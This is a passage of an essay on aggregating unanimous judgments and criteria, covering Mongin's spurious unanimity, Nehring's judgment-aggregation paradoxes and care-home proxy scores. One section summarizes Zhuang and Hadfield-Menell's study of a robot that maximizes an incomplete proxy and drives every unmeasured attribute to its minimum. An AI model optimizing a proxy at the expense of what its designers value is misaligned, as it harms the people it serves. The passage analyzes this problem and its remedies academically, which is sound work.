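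The restriction also removes a contradiction that Mongin had discovered earlier. In 1995 he proved that, under some technical conditions, an observer who maximizes expected utility and obeys weak Pareto has to copy a single individual's probabilities or a single individual's utilities. Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, call this his most celebrated result on the subject and report that he traced the problem to spurious unanimity. Giving the observer more flexible preferences doesn't seem to help much. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a new impossibility for a broader class of preferences, where it is still difficult to follow unanimity without ignoring somebody. Under Mongin's restricted principle, the observer can take everybody into account.

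Mongin nevertheless rejects the restricted principle, because people can agree on their probabilities and utilities and still mislead the observer. His example uses an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. The observer, who sees neither ball, asks each person whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even (zero or two) or odd (one). All three know the procedure.

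Somebody who has drawn a white ball knows that the total is even only if the other person drew white as well, which has a probability of 10%. So she reports that an odd total is more likely, and on her evidence she is right to. Somebody who has drawn a black ball gives an even total a probability of 90%. There are three possible outcomes:

| Balls drawn | Probability | Reports | White balls |
|---|---|---|---|
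| Both black | 81% | Both think an even total more likely | 0 (even) |
| One of each | 18% | The drawers disagree | 1 (odd) |
| Both white | 1% | Both think an odd total more likely | 2 (even) |

Each drawer's report is correct nine times in ten. But when both report that an odd total is more likely, they must both have drawn white balls, so the total must be even. Averaging their probabilities of an even total would not reveal this, because any weighted average of 10% and 10% is 10%.

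Treating the two reports as independent pieces of evidence is even worse. Before anyone reports, the odds on an odd total are 18 to 82. One report from a person who drew white multiplies them by 41, to 9 to 1. An observer who multiplied by 41 again for the second report would put them at 369 to 1. But the second report rules out an odd total, because that requires exactly one white ball and now there are two.

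The observer can work this out only by knowing which ball each person saw. If both people had looked at the same ball and nobody had seen the other one, they would again each give an even total a probability of 10%, but the observer should now agree with them, because the second report adds nothing to the first. The same two reports therefore support a probability of either 10% or 100%, depending on whether both people saw the same ball.

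This becomes an objection to the restricted principle if the observer must choose between two bets on behalf of the drawers. One pays a prize if the total is odd, and the other pays the same prize if it is even. Two people who have drawn white balls both prefer the bet on odd. They agree on the probabilities and both want the prize, so the restricted principle requires the observer to choose that bet, which is certain to lose. Mongin proves more generally that the restricted principle requires an observer who maximizes expected utility to follow any unanimous judgment that one event is more probable than another, and the urn is a counterexample to that requirement.

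The problem disappears if the drawers tell each other what they reported. Each then realizes the other drew a white ball, both become certain that the total is even, and the observer can safely follow them. Mongin suspects that harder examples need several rounds of reporting, and that no fixed number of rounds would be enough in every case.

### Later restrictions on the Pareto principle

Economists have since proposed other restrictions, which differ in how much the observer has to know about people's reasons. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who have agreed to a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to being killed, and each thinks he has at least an 85% chance of winning. At 85%, fighting has an expected utility of 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10, so both prefer the duel. If we average their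 beliefs and tastes instead, each man has an even chance of winning and either result has a utility of −2, which is worse than no duel. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, not that it shouldn't take place.

They apply the Pareto condition only to options for which everyone agrees on the probabilities of the possible outcomes. An observer who uses this condition has to check what people believe but not where their beliefs came from, so the urn is still a problem. Pivato and Tchouante make this objection in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2024). They call the problem "complementary ignorance", because people may agree on a probability only because each of them lacks information that the others have. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) illustrates it with bets on horses. In a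 simple version with three horses, one person knows that horse 1 can't win and the other knows that horse 2 can't. Both give horse 3 a probability of one half. If a bet on horses 1 and 2 together pays slightly more than a bet on horse 3, both people prefer it, although their combined information implies that horse 3 will win.

Pivato and Tchouante add that an observer who knew people's beliefs well enough to apply the restriction could already have pooled their information. In the horse race, the observer would see that one person gives horse 1 no chance and the other gives horse 2 no chance, and wouldn't need their preferences between the bets. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) discusses another restriction, under which society must respect unanimity whenever people have the same tastes over the relevant outcomes. Both people at the races want to win money,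 so this rule also favors the losing bet.

Ten years after the duel paper, Gilboa and Schmeidler joined Samuelson in proposing a test that doesn't require the observer to know anybody's beliefs. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2014) requires that everybody affected prefers x to y, and that at least one set of probabilities exists under which they would all still prefer x if they all accepted it. If a computer scientist gives her start-up a 90% chance of success and an investor gives it 30%, their agreement to share the risk passes the test, because both would still want the deal if they both believed the higher figure. The bridge fails because its two groups of supporters have opposite values, so no single probability of $E$ would make both groups prefer it. An observer can work this out from their utilities alone.

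The test requires only that one set of beliefs could justify the choice for everyone, and nobody has to hold those beliefs. In one of the paper's examples, Abigail and Bart each have 2 units of money and consider a joint investment. Abigail would receive 3, 0 or 4 units in three possible states of the world, and Bart would receive 0, 3 or 4. She is certain of the first state and he is certain of the second, so both want to invest. They pass the test because each would expect 7/3 units if they thought the three states equally likely. But neither thinks so, and if either is right about the state, the other will lose everything.

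The same paper considers two defenses of the unrestricted principle. The first is that probabilities in Savage's theory only summarize a person's choices and don't represent beliefs, so the two groups in L have no contradictory beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues find this coherent but unhelpful, because people ask experts for probabilities, and criticize and revise them in ways that make no sense for tastes. The second is that people who knowingly bet against each other should be free to do so. Gilboa and colleagues don't accept this in general, and they can't imagine anyone arguing this on behalf of a pension fund that invests other people's money. Neither defense applies to criteria, because criteria don't make choices and have no freedom to respect.

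### Scores and their causes

Criteria have no beliefs or values, and so no reasons, but every score has causes, and a chooser can ask about these as Mongin's observer asks about reasons. A low fall count gives the family a reason to choose home x only if they know, or can fairly assume, that something good for the residents keeps it low. This condition is the counterpart of claim (ii) for proxy criteria. It doesn't apply to constitutive criteria, such as falls for the man with brittle bones, who benefits from fewer falls whatever the cause.

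Claim (iii) has no counterpart for criteria. Mongin takes the Pareto principle to be individualistic, so he limits the observer to people's preferences and reasons and lets her add no considerations of her own. A family doesn't have to rely on published figures alone. They can visit the home, talk to a nurse or ask to see the medication records. If they don't trust the agreement among the figures, they can settle the question in a way that Mongin's observer can't.

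Criteria can also favor the same option through different causes without being faulty. A vacation may be cheap because it is out of season and good for getting outdoors because it is in the mountains, and the traveller has no reason to object. Among proxies, different causes can even make agreement more convincing. If home x has few falls because its staff walk with the residents, and few quarrels because all the residents have their own rooms, the family has learned two good things about it. Mongin's requirement that everybody share the same reasons would be much too strict here. The family needs to know whether the causes are related to the residents' wellbeing.

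Agreement among proxies most resembles the bridge case when each score improves through a different irrelevant cause. Suppose home z reports few falls because most of its residents are bedridden, few night wanderers because its night staff seldom fill in the forms, and few quarrels because it counts only those that end in injury. Home z does well on all three measures, but their agreement has no common basis, just as the modernizers and traditionalists have no common basis for wanting the bridge. The comparison isn't exact, because the two groups' beliefs can't both be true, while all three facts about z can be.

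Different irrelevant causes rarely coincide, but a search for high scores tends to find the cases where they do. If each of the three causes affects one home in ten, independently of the others, all three affect one home in a thousand. A family comparing two local homes will probably never see one. A website that ranks 5,000 homes will have about five of them on average, and they will tend to appear near the top. A fourth figure with its own independent source of error, also present in one home in ten, would reduce the expected number from five to 0.5.

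A shared failure is different because a single cause improves all the scores. If one home in ten sedates its residents, the website lists 500 homes in which sedation lowers falls, wandering and quarrels together. Adding a fourth figure that sedation also lowers, such as the number of night-time calls for help, would leave all 500 near the top, and so would adding a dozen more. To guard against sedation, the website would need a figure that sedation worsens or doesn't affect, such as the hours residents spend out of their chairs.

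Mongin's definition of spurious unanimity doesn't cover shared failures. Suppose that everybody in L wants to keep the old way of life and believes a false newspaper report that T's businessmen have no interest in the country. They agree on what they want and on what will happen, so their unanimity is genuine by Mongin's definition, and his restricted principle would have the observer endorse a bridge that destroys the way of life they all want to keep. The agreement also satisfies the restrictions of 2004 and 2014, since everybody has the same beliefs. Mongin says explicitly that his argument concerns how reasons are distributed across society, and he sets aside the possibility that the reasons themselves are inadequate, which is the main worry with proxy criteria.

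Some later work comes closer to it. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* proposes counting unanimity only under beliefs that society can consider reasonable. This would exclude the newspaper's claim if society had reason to doubt it. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) describes a decision maker who doubts the expertise of a whole panel. The experts all value an option at 100, but their beliefs differ so much that she doesn't trust the figure, and she violates the Pareto principle by choosing something safer. According to the paper, following a unanimous panel is more plausible when the decision maker is confident in its credibility. But she doubts the experts because their beliefs diverge, and the readers of a single newspaper would not show that divergence.

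The urn has a closer counterpart among criteria than the bridge does, because it depends on how reports came about and not on whether anyone's reasons conflict. Suppose a region has 100 care homes, of which 50 are attentive, 40 are ordinary and 10 sedate their residents. All 10 sedating homes have very few falls and very few night wanderers. Among the attentive homes, 20 have very few falls, 20 have very few wanderers, and 8 of these have both. None of the ordinary homes has either. A family that knows only that a home has very few falls should be encouraged, because 20 of the 30 such homes are attentive, compared with half of all homes. The same is true of a family that knows only about the wanderers. But of the 18 homes with very few of both, 8 are attentive and 10 sedate their residents, so a family that knows both figures should be less confident that the home is attentive than if it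 knew neither.

The two drawers could have corrected their reports by talking to each other. A fall count isn't revised in light of the figure for night wanderers, so the family has to combine the two figures themselves. To do that, they need some idea of how many homes use sedation. If none did, only the 8 attentive homes would have both figures so low, and the family could choose any of them with confidence.

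## Nehring's tort panel

In Mongin's urn example, the observer errs by taking two matching reports at face value instead of working out what each drawer saw. A court with several judges can likewise combine either the judges' verdicts or the findings behind them. Judgment aggregation is the theory of combining several parties' yes-or-no judgments on connected propositions into one consistent set. Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, traces the theory to work on multi-judge courts by the American legal theorists Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager.

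The economist Klaus Nehring found that the two methods can conflict even when every judge reaches the same verdict. In *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (2005), he describes three judges who must decide whether a defendant owes damages in a tort case, a civil suit over a wrong. The law requires the defendant to pay if and only if he had a duty to take care, he behaved negligently, and his negligence caused the damage.

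| | Duty | Negligence | Causation | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority on each premise | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? |

All three judges would deny damages, because each rejects a different premise. But each premise has the support of two judges, so a panel that votes on the premises and then applies the law has to award damages that all its members would deny. The same table could describe three referees who each reject a paper, one because it isn't valid, one because it isn't new and one because it isn't interesting.

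### Overruling a majority and overruling everyone

In the ordinary doctrinal paradox, the court overrules only a majority of its judges. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, gives Kornhauser and Sager's example of a contract dispute. The defendant owes damages if the contract was valid and he broke it. One judge thinks the contract was valid but the defendant kept it. Another thinks he broke it but it was invalid. The third thinks it was valid and he broke it. A majority vote on each issue leads to damages, although two of the three judges would deny them.

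Nehring sees nothing genuinely paradoxical in this, since it would be odd if taking reasons into account could never change a decision. The court has also sided with one of its own members, because the third judge agrees with it on both issues and on the result. On the tort panel, nobody holds the set of findings that the panel adopts, and everybody opposes its verdict. If the judges care only about whether the defendant pays, the award violates the Pareto principle. (It need not do so if they also care about precedents, such as the panel's ruling on the duty of care.)

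### Which decisions allow an escape

The tort panel can avoid the conflict by accepting a premise only if more than two thirds of the judges affirm it. Fewer than a third of the judges then reject each accepted premise. If the panel accepts all three premises, the judges who reject at least one are fewer than the whole panel, so at least one judge affirms all three and would award damages.

This escape works only if every premise is necessary. Suppose instead that a university gives tenure to anyone who meets at least two of four standards (research, teaching, service and reputation). A committee of three votes on each standard separately, using the same threshold for all four.

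- The committee requires two or three votes for a standard. One member accepts research and teaching, another research and service, and the third research and reputation. All three would give the candidate tenure, but only research gets more than one vote, so the committee refuses.
- The committee requires only one vote. One member accepts only teaching, another only service, and the third only reputation. None of them would give the candidate tenure, but the committee finds that she meets three standards and gives it to her.

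Nehring proves that more sophisticated voting rules can also overturn a unanimous verdict. Suppose a decision requires at least $L$ of $K$ premises to hold, where $K \geq 4$ and $1 < L < K$. Then every non-dictatorial rule that decides the premises one at a time overturns a unanimous verdict in at least one possible case. He assumes that an extra vote for a premise never counts against it, and that the group follows its members when they all agree on a premise.

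The proof is short for rules that count every vote equally. Suppose the group accepts a premise when more than a certain fraction of members affirm it, where the fraction can differ between premises. These thresholds must average at least $1 - 1/L$ to respect every unanimous no on the decision, and at most $1/(K - L + 1)$ to respect every unanimous yes. When the decision requires two of four premises ($L = 2$, $K = 4$), the average would have to be at least one half and at most one third. When it requires two of three, both limits are one half, and ordinary majority voting works.

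His general result covers what he calls indecomposable decisions, in which no single premise is necessary or sufficient for a yes. If such a decision depends on at least five premises, and accepting another premise never turns a yes into a no, every non-dictatorial premise-by-premise rule can overturn a unanimous verdict. For some other decisions, a non-dictatorial rule can always respect unanimity, but it may have to give some member a veto over a premise. This is the case, for example, when one premise is enough by itself for a yes and the decision otherwise requires two of three others.

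The group could also stop deciding the premises separately. Nehring considers a rule that chooses the consistent set of findings, including the final verdict, whose least-supported finding has the most support. This rule never overturns a unanimous verdict, but opinions about one premise can change the group's finding on another. In his example, seven judges consider a claim that requires both duty and negligence. Three accept the duty and four accept the negligence, so the panel finds negligence but no duty. Then two judges who had rejected both premises change their minds about the duty. The duty now has five votes, but only two judges would award damages. To refuse damages consistently, the panel has to drop its finding of negligence, although nobody has changed their mind about it. Nehring thinks the new finding looks like a rationalization after the fact.

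### An investment with a 9% chance

The conflict remains when probabilities replace the yes-or-no findings. In Nehring's example, two partners consider an investment whose profits they would share equally. The investment pays back ten times the stake if two independent events both occur, and nothing otherwise, so it is worth making if its chance of success is above 10%.

| | First event | Second event | Both events | Invest? |
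|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 | 90% | 10% | 9% | No |
| Partner 2 | 10% | 90% | 9% | No |
| Pooled estimates | 50% | 50% | 25% | Yes |

Each partner multiplies 0.9 by 0.1 and declines. If they average their estimates for each event before multiplying, they get 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and should invest.

Using the geometric mean instead avoids the conflict here. For 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.3, which again gives the investment a 9% chance. But Nehring shows that for some decisions, no method that pools the estimates event by event and treats everyone alike can always respect unanimity. His proof uses six independent events in three pairs, and a project that succeeds if both events in any pair occur. For example, suppose that each of three people gives two of the events a 60% chance and the other four a 10% chance. If each person's two likely events form a pair, everybody puts the project's chance of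 success at about 37%. If they belong to different pairs, everybody puts it at about 13%. Both patterns can give every event one estimate of 60% and two of 10%, so the pooled estimates and the group's decision are the same for both. With a threshold of 25%, everybody wants to go ahead in the first case and nobody does in the second, so the group's decision must go against a unanimous view in one of them.

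### Shared self-interest and shared responsibility

Nehring then asks whether to give up unanimity or the premise-by-premise method. He assumes that all the judgments are common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows them, knows that everybody else knows them, and so on. The partners have finished talking and still disagree. This excludes cases like the urn, where the drawers hadn't heard each other's reports.

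If the partners are investing their own money, Nehring thinks there is a strong case for following their unanimous judgment. They have a shared self-interest in the result, and both still believe 9% even though they know that pooling their estimates gives 25%. Insisting on investing would be paternalistic, because it would override their beliefs for their own good.

A paternalist could appeal to the common prior assumption that rational people start from the same probabilities and differ only because they have seen different evidence. Robert Aumann proved that people who share a prior can't disagree when their opinions are common knowledge, so the assumption implies that at least one of the partners isn't fully rational. Nehring mentions two defenses of the Pareto principle against this argument. The pluralist defense rejects the common prior assumption, so the partners' disagreement isn't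 evidence that either has made a mistake. The liberal defense may accept the assumption but holds that people have a right to make mistakes in their own affairs.

Now suppose the two are trustees investing on behalf of a child. Nehring calls this shared responsibility. The trustees' own preferences no longer count, and their judgments are only information for deciding what is best for the child. The liberal defense fails because trustees aren't free to make mistakes with somebody else's money. Nehring thinks the pluralist defense fails too. The 25% is now the group's belief, and using it for the group's decision doesn't imply that either trustee should give up 9%.

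According to Nehring, the trustees' agreement on 9% adds no evidence when the premises are epistemically independent, meaning that the evidence about one has no bearing on the other. In that case, the trustees' estimates for the two events contain everything they know about the investment, and each trustee calculated 9% from those estimates. Their answers match only because the trustee who is optimistic about the first event is pessimistic about the second, and Nehring argues that such a pattern across people shouldn't affect the decision.

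The argument is easiest to accept when people know different things. Suppose an operation is safe only if the patient's heart and kidneys are both strong enough. The heart specialist thinks the heart is fine but the kidneys are too weak, and the kidney specialist thinks the reverse. Both advise against operating, but each objects because of the organ he knows less about. A hospital that trusts each specialist on his own organ will operate, which seems sensible. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, show more generally that, under plausible conditions, a group can't give different members the final say on different propositions and also accept whatever all its members accept. Nehring points out that common knowledge removes much of the reason for relying on experts, since everybody would already have learned what the experts know.

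For the trustees, the claim that the pattern doesn't matter is open to doubt. Suppose that for each event, one of them has the right probability and we can't tell which. If who is right about one event is independent of who is right about the other, the chance of success is 81%, 9%, 9% or 1%, depending on who is right about what, and the average is 25%. But if one trustee is right about both events, the chance is 9% whichever trustee it is, and the unanimous verdict is correct. Nehring grants that the pattern of people's judgments might be informative if they aren't fully rational, but he doesn't pursue this.

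Nehring also accepts the odd consequence that if one of the two trustees were only an onlooker, the other should decline the investment they should make together, although everybody has the same information in both situations. He suggests that people who share a responsibility form an agent that we can't reduce to its members. But it is hard to see why the second person's estimates should count as evidence while she is a trustee and stop counting when she resigns.

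### Agreeing that p or q

In *Factoring out the impossibility of logical aggregation*, Mongin (2008) also traces part of the problem to unanimity. An earlier theorem required the group's judgment on each proposition to depend only on its members' judgments on that proposition. The theorem implied that, for suitably connected propositions, either the group's judgments never vary or one member dictates them all. Mongin finds the requirement unreasonable for compound propositions. Suppose p is the proposition that the government should balance the budget, and q that it should legalize marijuana. Before deciding on "p or q", a group ought to know what its members think of p and of q, not only of the combination.

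He therefore applies the independence requirement only to atomic propositions, which contain no "and", "or" or other logical connective. The unanimity requirement still covers every proposition, atomic or compound, so the group must accept whatever all its members accept. He proves that only a dictatorship meets both requirements when the set of propositions is sufficiently connected and includes at least three atomic ones.

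Majority voting shows how they conflict. Suppose one person accepts only p, another only q, and a third only r. All three accept "p or q or r", but a majority rejects each part, so a group that decides each part by majority vote must reject the whole. Similarly, all three judges on the tort panel accept "there was no duty, or no negligence, or no causation", each because of a part that the other two reject.

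Mongin concludes that unanimity on a compound proposition can be spurious, as it was with the bridge. Everybody may accept "p or q", some because they accept p and reject q, and others because they accept q and reject p. He suggests restricting unanimity, too, to atomic propositions, which allows majority voting on them. Ten years later, in *Judgment Aggregation*, he confirms that a more general impossibility also disappears if unanimity applies only to the premises, but he calls unanimity on all propositions a defensible requirement. *How perspective-based aggregation undermines the Pareto principle* (Sher, 2020) extends the case against the principle from people's reasons to the wider perspectives behind them.

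The restriction to atomic propositions helps only as far as the language separates people's reasons. Mongin observes that a more expressive logic can break an atomic proposition into parts, but he replies that the restriction can then apply to the new logic's own atomic propositions. Someone reading inspection reports may not have those finer propositions. Two inspectors can both tick "safe" for a care home, one because it has few falls, despite its infections, and the other because it has few infections, despite its falls. On the form, "safe" is atomic, so the inspectors appear to agree on a single finding.

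### Criteria as informational inputs

Proxy criteria have no stake in the outcome, so neither the liberal nor the pluralist defense applies to them, and their agreement matters only as evidence. (Human raters are a less clear case, because they are people but often serve as measuring instruments.) The family choosing a home for the father is in the trustees' position, and the published figures are the information they use.

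Nehring assumes common knowledge, but proxy criteria don't meet this assumption because their scores don't change in response to one another. A better model is Mongin's suggestion about the doctrinal paradox, in which three judges each decide alone and a fourth judge later asks whether to use only their verdicts or their findings as well.

Suppose the fourth judge sees the tort panel's table. He initially thinks each premise is as likely to be true as false, independently of the others, and he knows that each judge is right about any premise four times in five, with independent errors. A premise upheld by two votes to one is then 80% likely to be true. The probability that all three premises hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, so on the balance of probabilities he should award damages. From any one judge's findings alone, the probability would be only 12.8%. But if the judges are right only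 seven times in ten, the probability that all three premises hold is 34.3%, and he should follow the unanimous verdict. He should award damages only if the judges' accuracy is above about 79%. The premise-by-premise vote would award them at any accuracy, so it is no more reliable as a general rule than unanimity.

A procedure can also overturn unanimity without any evidence in its favor. Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2016), in *Unanimity overruled*, show that this can happen when a group takes majority votes on linked questions one after another. Suppose that the family compares four homes, and that the published figures rank them from best to worst as follows:

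- Falls: x, y, z, w.
- Night wandering: w, x, y, z.
- Quarrels: z, w, x, y.

The family compares the homes in pairs and keeps whichever wins on two of the three figures. Home w eliminates x, z eliminates w, and y eliminates z, so the family ends up with y, although x is better than y on all three figures. The order of the comparisons provides no evidence about the homes, however good or bad the figures are as evidence.

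The tort panel is different because its judges make separate findings, and voting on each finding can correct individual mistakes. If the defendant does owe damages, each judge has made exactly one mistake, and the other two outvote it. Proxies that somebody has optimized tend to err together. Suppose three guides to care homes each recommend a home if its residents are safe and content, and all three measure contentment by the number of quarrels. If a home sedates its residents, all three guides record them as safe and content. The family gets the same unanimous recommendation whether they count the guides' verdicts or vote on each finding.

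The judges in the tort table contradict each other on every premise, so an outsider can tell that some of them are wrong before knowing which. A family reading the three guides would get no such warning. The guides' findings never conflict, so examining them line by line would only make the family more confident in the home.

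## Improving every measured attribute while an unmeasured one runs down

A list of criteria that leaves something out can still lead to a good choice, because the home with the best figures may also do well on whatever the figures miss. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how the omitted attributes end up suffering when someone keeps improving the listed ones and every improvement draws on the same limited resources. The paper is about AI systems, whose designers usually can't specify everything they care about, but the proof doesn't depend on the optimizer being a machine.

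### A robot with a partial list

In their model, a state of the world $s$ is a list of $L$ numbers, one for each attribute the designer values. The true value $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. The constraint $C(s) \leq 0$ represents limited resources. $C$ also rises with every attribute, so once resources are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lower bound.

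The designer gives a robot a proxy that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, where $J < L$. The proxy can weigh them in any way, as long as it increases with each one. The robot then changes the world gradually, always staying within the constraint, and eventually raises the proxy as high as the constraint allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the path it takes.

They illustrate the model with a recommendation system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four. No attribute can fall below zero, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. If the system raises revenue and engagement together, the total climbs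 to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the other two reach zero.

By Theorem 1, if the robot's path settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound there. Suppose instead that a missing attribute were above its lower bound. The robot could reduce that attribute a little and use the freed resources to increase a measured one. That would raise the proxy, which doesn't depend on the missing attribute, so the robot could not have finished.

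The same step works for weak Pareto. The robot can share the freed resources among all the measured attributes, which makes the new state better than the old one on every measured criterion. So if a state leaves an unmeasured attribute above its lower bound, weak Pareto ranks some other feasible state higher. A chooser who wants the top-ranked state has to run every unmeasured attribute down to its lower bound, however she weighs the measured ones.

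The model also implies that once all the resources are in use, the measured attributes can't all rise unless an unmeasured one falls. If every measure then improves, an unmeasured attribute must have fallen, and the only doubt is whether that loss outweighs the gains.

### Twelve hours a week

Suppose a school divides 12 hours a week between reading ($a$), arithmetic ($b$) and play ($c$), and the true value of a timetable is $\ln a + \ln b + \ln c$. An extra hour of any activity therefore adds less value the more of it the children already have. Inspectors record only reading and arithmetic, and the school keeps moving time from play to the other two.

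| Reading | Arithmetic | Play | True value | Weak Pareto's ranking over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.99 | |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.16 | Right |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3.91 | Wrong |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 3.41 | Wrong |
| 5.9 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 1.94 | Wrong |

Both measures improve at every step, so weak Pareto ranks each timetable above all the earlier ones. The first step does make the children better off, but each later step makes them worse off, and once reading and arithmetic pass about 4.85 hours each, they are worse off than when the school started. The inspectors' figures show the same improvement for the first step as for the second, because both add an hour to reading and an hour to arithmetic.

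Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain such reversals using sensitivity, the change in true value per unit of resource spent on an attribute. Here, an attribute's sensitivity is one divided by the number of hours spent on it. At the start, sensitivity is 1/3 for reading and 1/6 for play, so the school gains by moving time out of play. At four hours each, the sensitivities are equal. In the last row, a little more time for play is worth about 30 times as much as a little more time for reading.

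### How far true value can fall

Theorem 1 doesn't show that the final state is bad, because the missing attributes might be worth little. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the loss can be any size. First, for every level $u$, the feasible states with true value at least $u$ must form a compact set, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than $u$. Second, at least one unmeasured attribute must be able to fall low enough. Optimizing any proxy that omits it will then push true value below $u$.

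The school shows how this works for $u = 3$. Among timetables worth at least 3, the most time that reading and arithmetic can take up together is about 11.38 hours. But the school can give them almost 12. Once it passes 11.38, the timetable is worth less than 3, whatever route the school took to get there. The same argument works for 2, for 0 and for −100, because the logarithm of the hours of play has no lower limit. (The example fits the model exactly if the attributes are the logarithms of the hours.)

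The result depends on a trade-off between the measured attributes and the unmeasured one. If the timetable began with idle hours, the school could fill those first and raise both scores without reducing play. If better readers also played more, play could increase along with the scores. There must also be a point at which the trade stops being worthwhile. If true value were $a + b + c$, it would stay at 12 however the school divided the time.

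A high enough minimum for the unmeasured attribute also prevents the damage. If the law guaranteed the children 2.3 hours of play, the school could raise reading and arithmetic equally until it reached that limit, and the timetable would still be slightly better than the original. Similarly, the recommendation system loses only a limited amount if diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. The school could instead stop early, but it can't tell from the two scores when to stop.

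### Limiting side effects and updating the proxy

The first remedy in the paper is to forbid the robot to change any unmeasured attribute. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy gives the true value of the measured attributes when the others stay at their starting levels. But in the school example this rule also blocks the one good step, because reading and arithmetic can't both rise while play is fixed at six hours. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to keep a robot from changing a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

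The second remedy is to keep revising the proxy. This requires assuming that the robot is efficient, meaning roughly that it reduces unmeasured attributes only as far as it must to increase the measured ones. A wasteful robot might destroy a great deal of an unmeasured attribute for a tiny gain in a measured one, and the best guarantee against such a robot comes from switching it off immediately. For an efficient robot, Theorem 3 shows that if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any small change that raises the proxy also raises true value. The designer lets the robot make such a change, then recalculates the sensitivities and updates the list of attributes in the proxy.

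In the school, reading and arithmetic are the right pair to measure until each takes up four hours. The guarantee ends at that point because all three sensitivities are equal. If the school has already reached the third row, the remedy is to start measuring play. The model allows this because it limits only how many attributes the proxy can contain at one time, not which ones. If the inspectors can't measure play, revising the proxy can't help. The designer also has to know which attributes are most sensitive, which requires knowing a good deal about true value.

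Combining the two remedies leads to the best state if each attribute brings diminishing returns (more exactly, if $U$ is concave and $C$ convex). At each stage, the proxy contains only the most sensitive and the least sensitive attribute, and the robot holds the rest constant. The school might first fix arithmetic at three hours and even out reading and play at 4.5 hours each, then adjust arithmetic against one of the others, and so on toward four hours for everything. Each step moves time from one attribute in the proxy to the other, so the proxy's criteria never agree, and weak Pareto plays no part in reaching the best timetable.

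### Which lists permit dominance

Decision analysts have long placed conditions on arguments from unanimous criteria. Roy and Bouyssou, in *Decision-aid*, say that option a "dominates" option b when a does at least as well as b on every criterion. This is a reason to think a is at least as good overall, whatever the values of the people involved. But they add that a family of criteria is helpful only if it is, among other things, exhaustive and non-redundant, and if the people involved understand and accept it.

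Bernard Roy required a "coherent family" of criteria to meet three conditions, which Bisdorff, in *Logical foundation of multicriteria preference aggregation*, sets out as follows:

- Exhaustiveness: the criteria take into account every consequence that matters to the comparison.
- Cohesion: if one option is significantly better on one criterion and level on the others, the decision maker regards it as at least as good overall.
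- Non-redundancy: the family contains no more criteria than it needs to satisfy the other two conditions.

Exhaustiveness and cohesion correspond closely to the completeness and monotonicity that the proof of weak Pareto needed. The school's list is cohesive, since more reading is always better if nothing else changes, but it isn't exhaustive. Weak Pareto doesn't require non-redundancy, which mainly prevents double counting.

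Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook, a standard work in decision analysis, gives a similar list. A good set of attributes should be complete, usable in practice, possible to evaluate in parts, free of double counting and as small as possible. Completeness and smallness conflict, because removing attributes risks losing one that matters.

Their textbook also allows proxy attributes, which make completeness harder to judge because a list can have an entry for every objective and still fail to measure one of them. Suppose the inspectors add the size of the playground as a proxy for play. The school can then enlarge the playground while cutting the time children spend there, and all three measures improve.

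### Checking that nothing is missing

Analysts often assume at the start that their list of attributes is exhaustive. *modelling preferences* makes this assumption openly, to identify each option with its list of scores. Two timetables with five hours each of reading and arithmetic then count as the same option, even if the children play for the remaining two hours in one and wait for the bus in the other.

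A parent could expose the omission by comparing those two timetables. If she prefers one even though their scores are identical, the list is missing something. She can make this judgment without a formula for true value. But if she is indifferent, she has learned little, because another pair with equal scores might differ in some other way. To confirm that a list is complete, she would have to know that options with the same scores never differ in true value, which requires knowing what true value depends on.

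Roy's *Coherent Criterion Family and Decision Aiding in the Description Problematic* offers no set rules for deriving a family of criteria automatically, but it describes a useful sign that one is missing, which is that a person sometimes can't judge one criterion without considering the others. If the parent can't say whether more reading is good until she knows how tired the children are, the list should probably include tiredness. Both tests rely on her noticing what is missing, but a doctor comparing two drugs that produce the same blood readings can't discover by reflection that one of them does a kind of harm nobody has measured.

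Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model suggests another check, one that doesn't require knowing what the missing attribute is worth. Reading and arithmetic together went from 6 hours to 11.8 in a week that still has 12, so everything else must have gone from 6 hours to 0.2. An outsider who has never thought about play can see that the school has given something up, and can ask what it was. The check works only if people can count the resource and the gains came from using more of it rather than from better teaching.

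If nobody can show that the criteria are exhaustive, it seems wise to say how much they cover. Bisdorff borrows an idea from the philosopher Charles Peirce, who thought that stating a belief properly takes two numbers, one for how strongly the evidence favors it and another for how much evidence there is. When the criteria are exhaustive, the first number is enough. For the school, the first number is as high as it can be, since both measures favor the last timetable. The second should be lower because the measures cover only two of the three things that matter, but the inspectors would have to know about the third to set it exactly.

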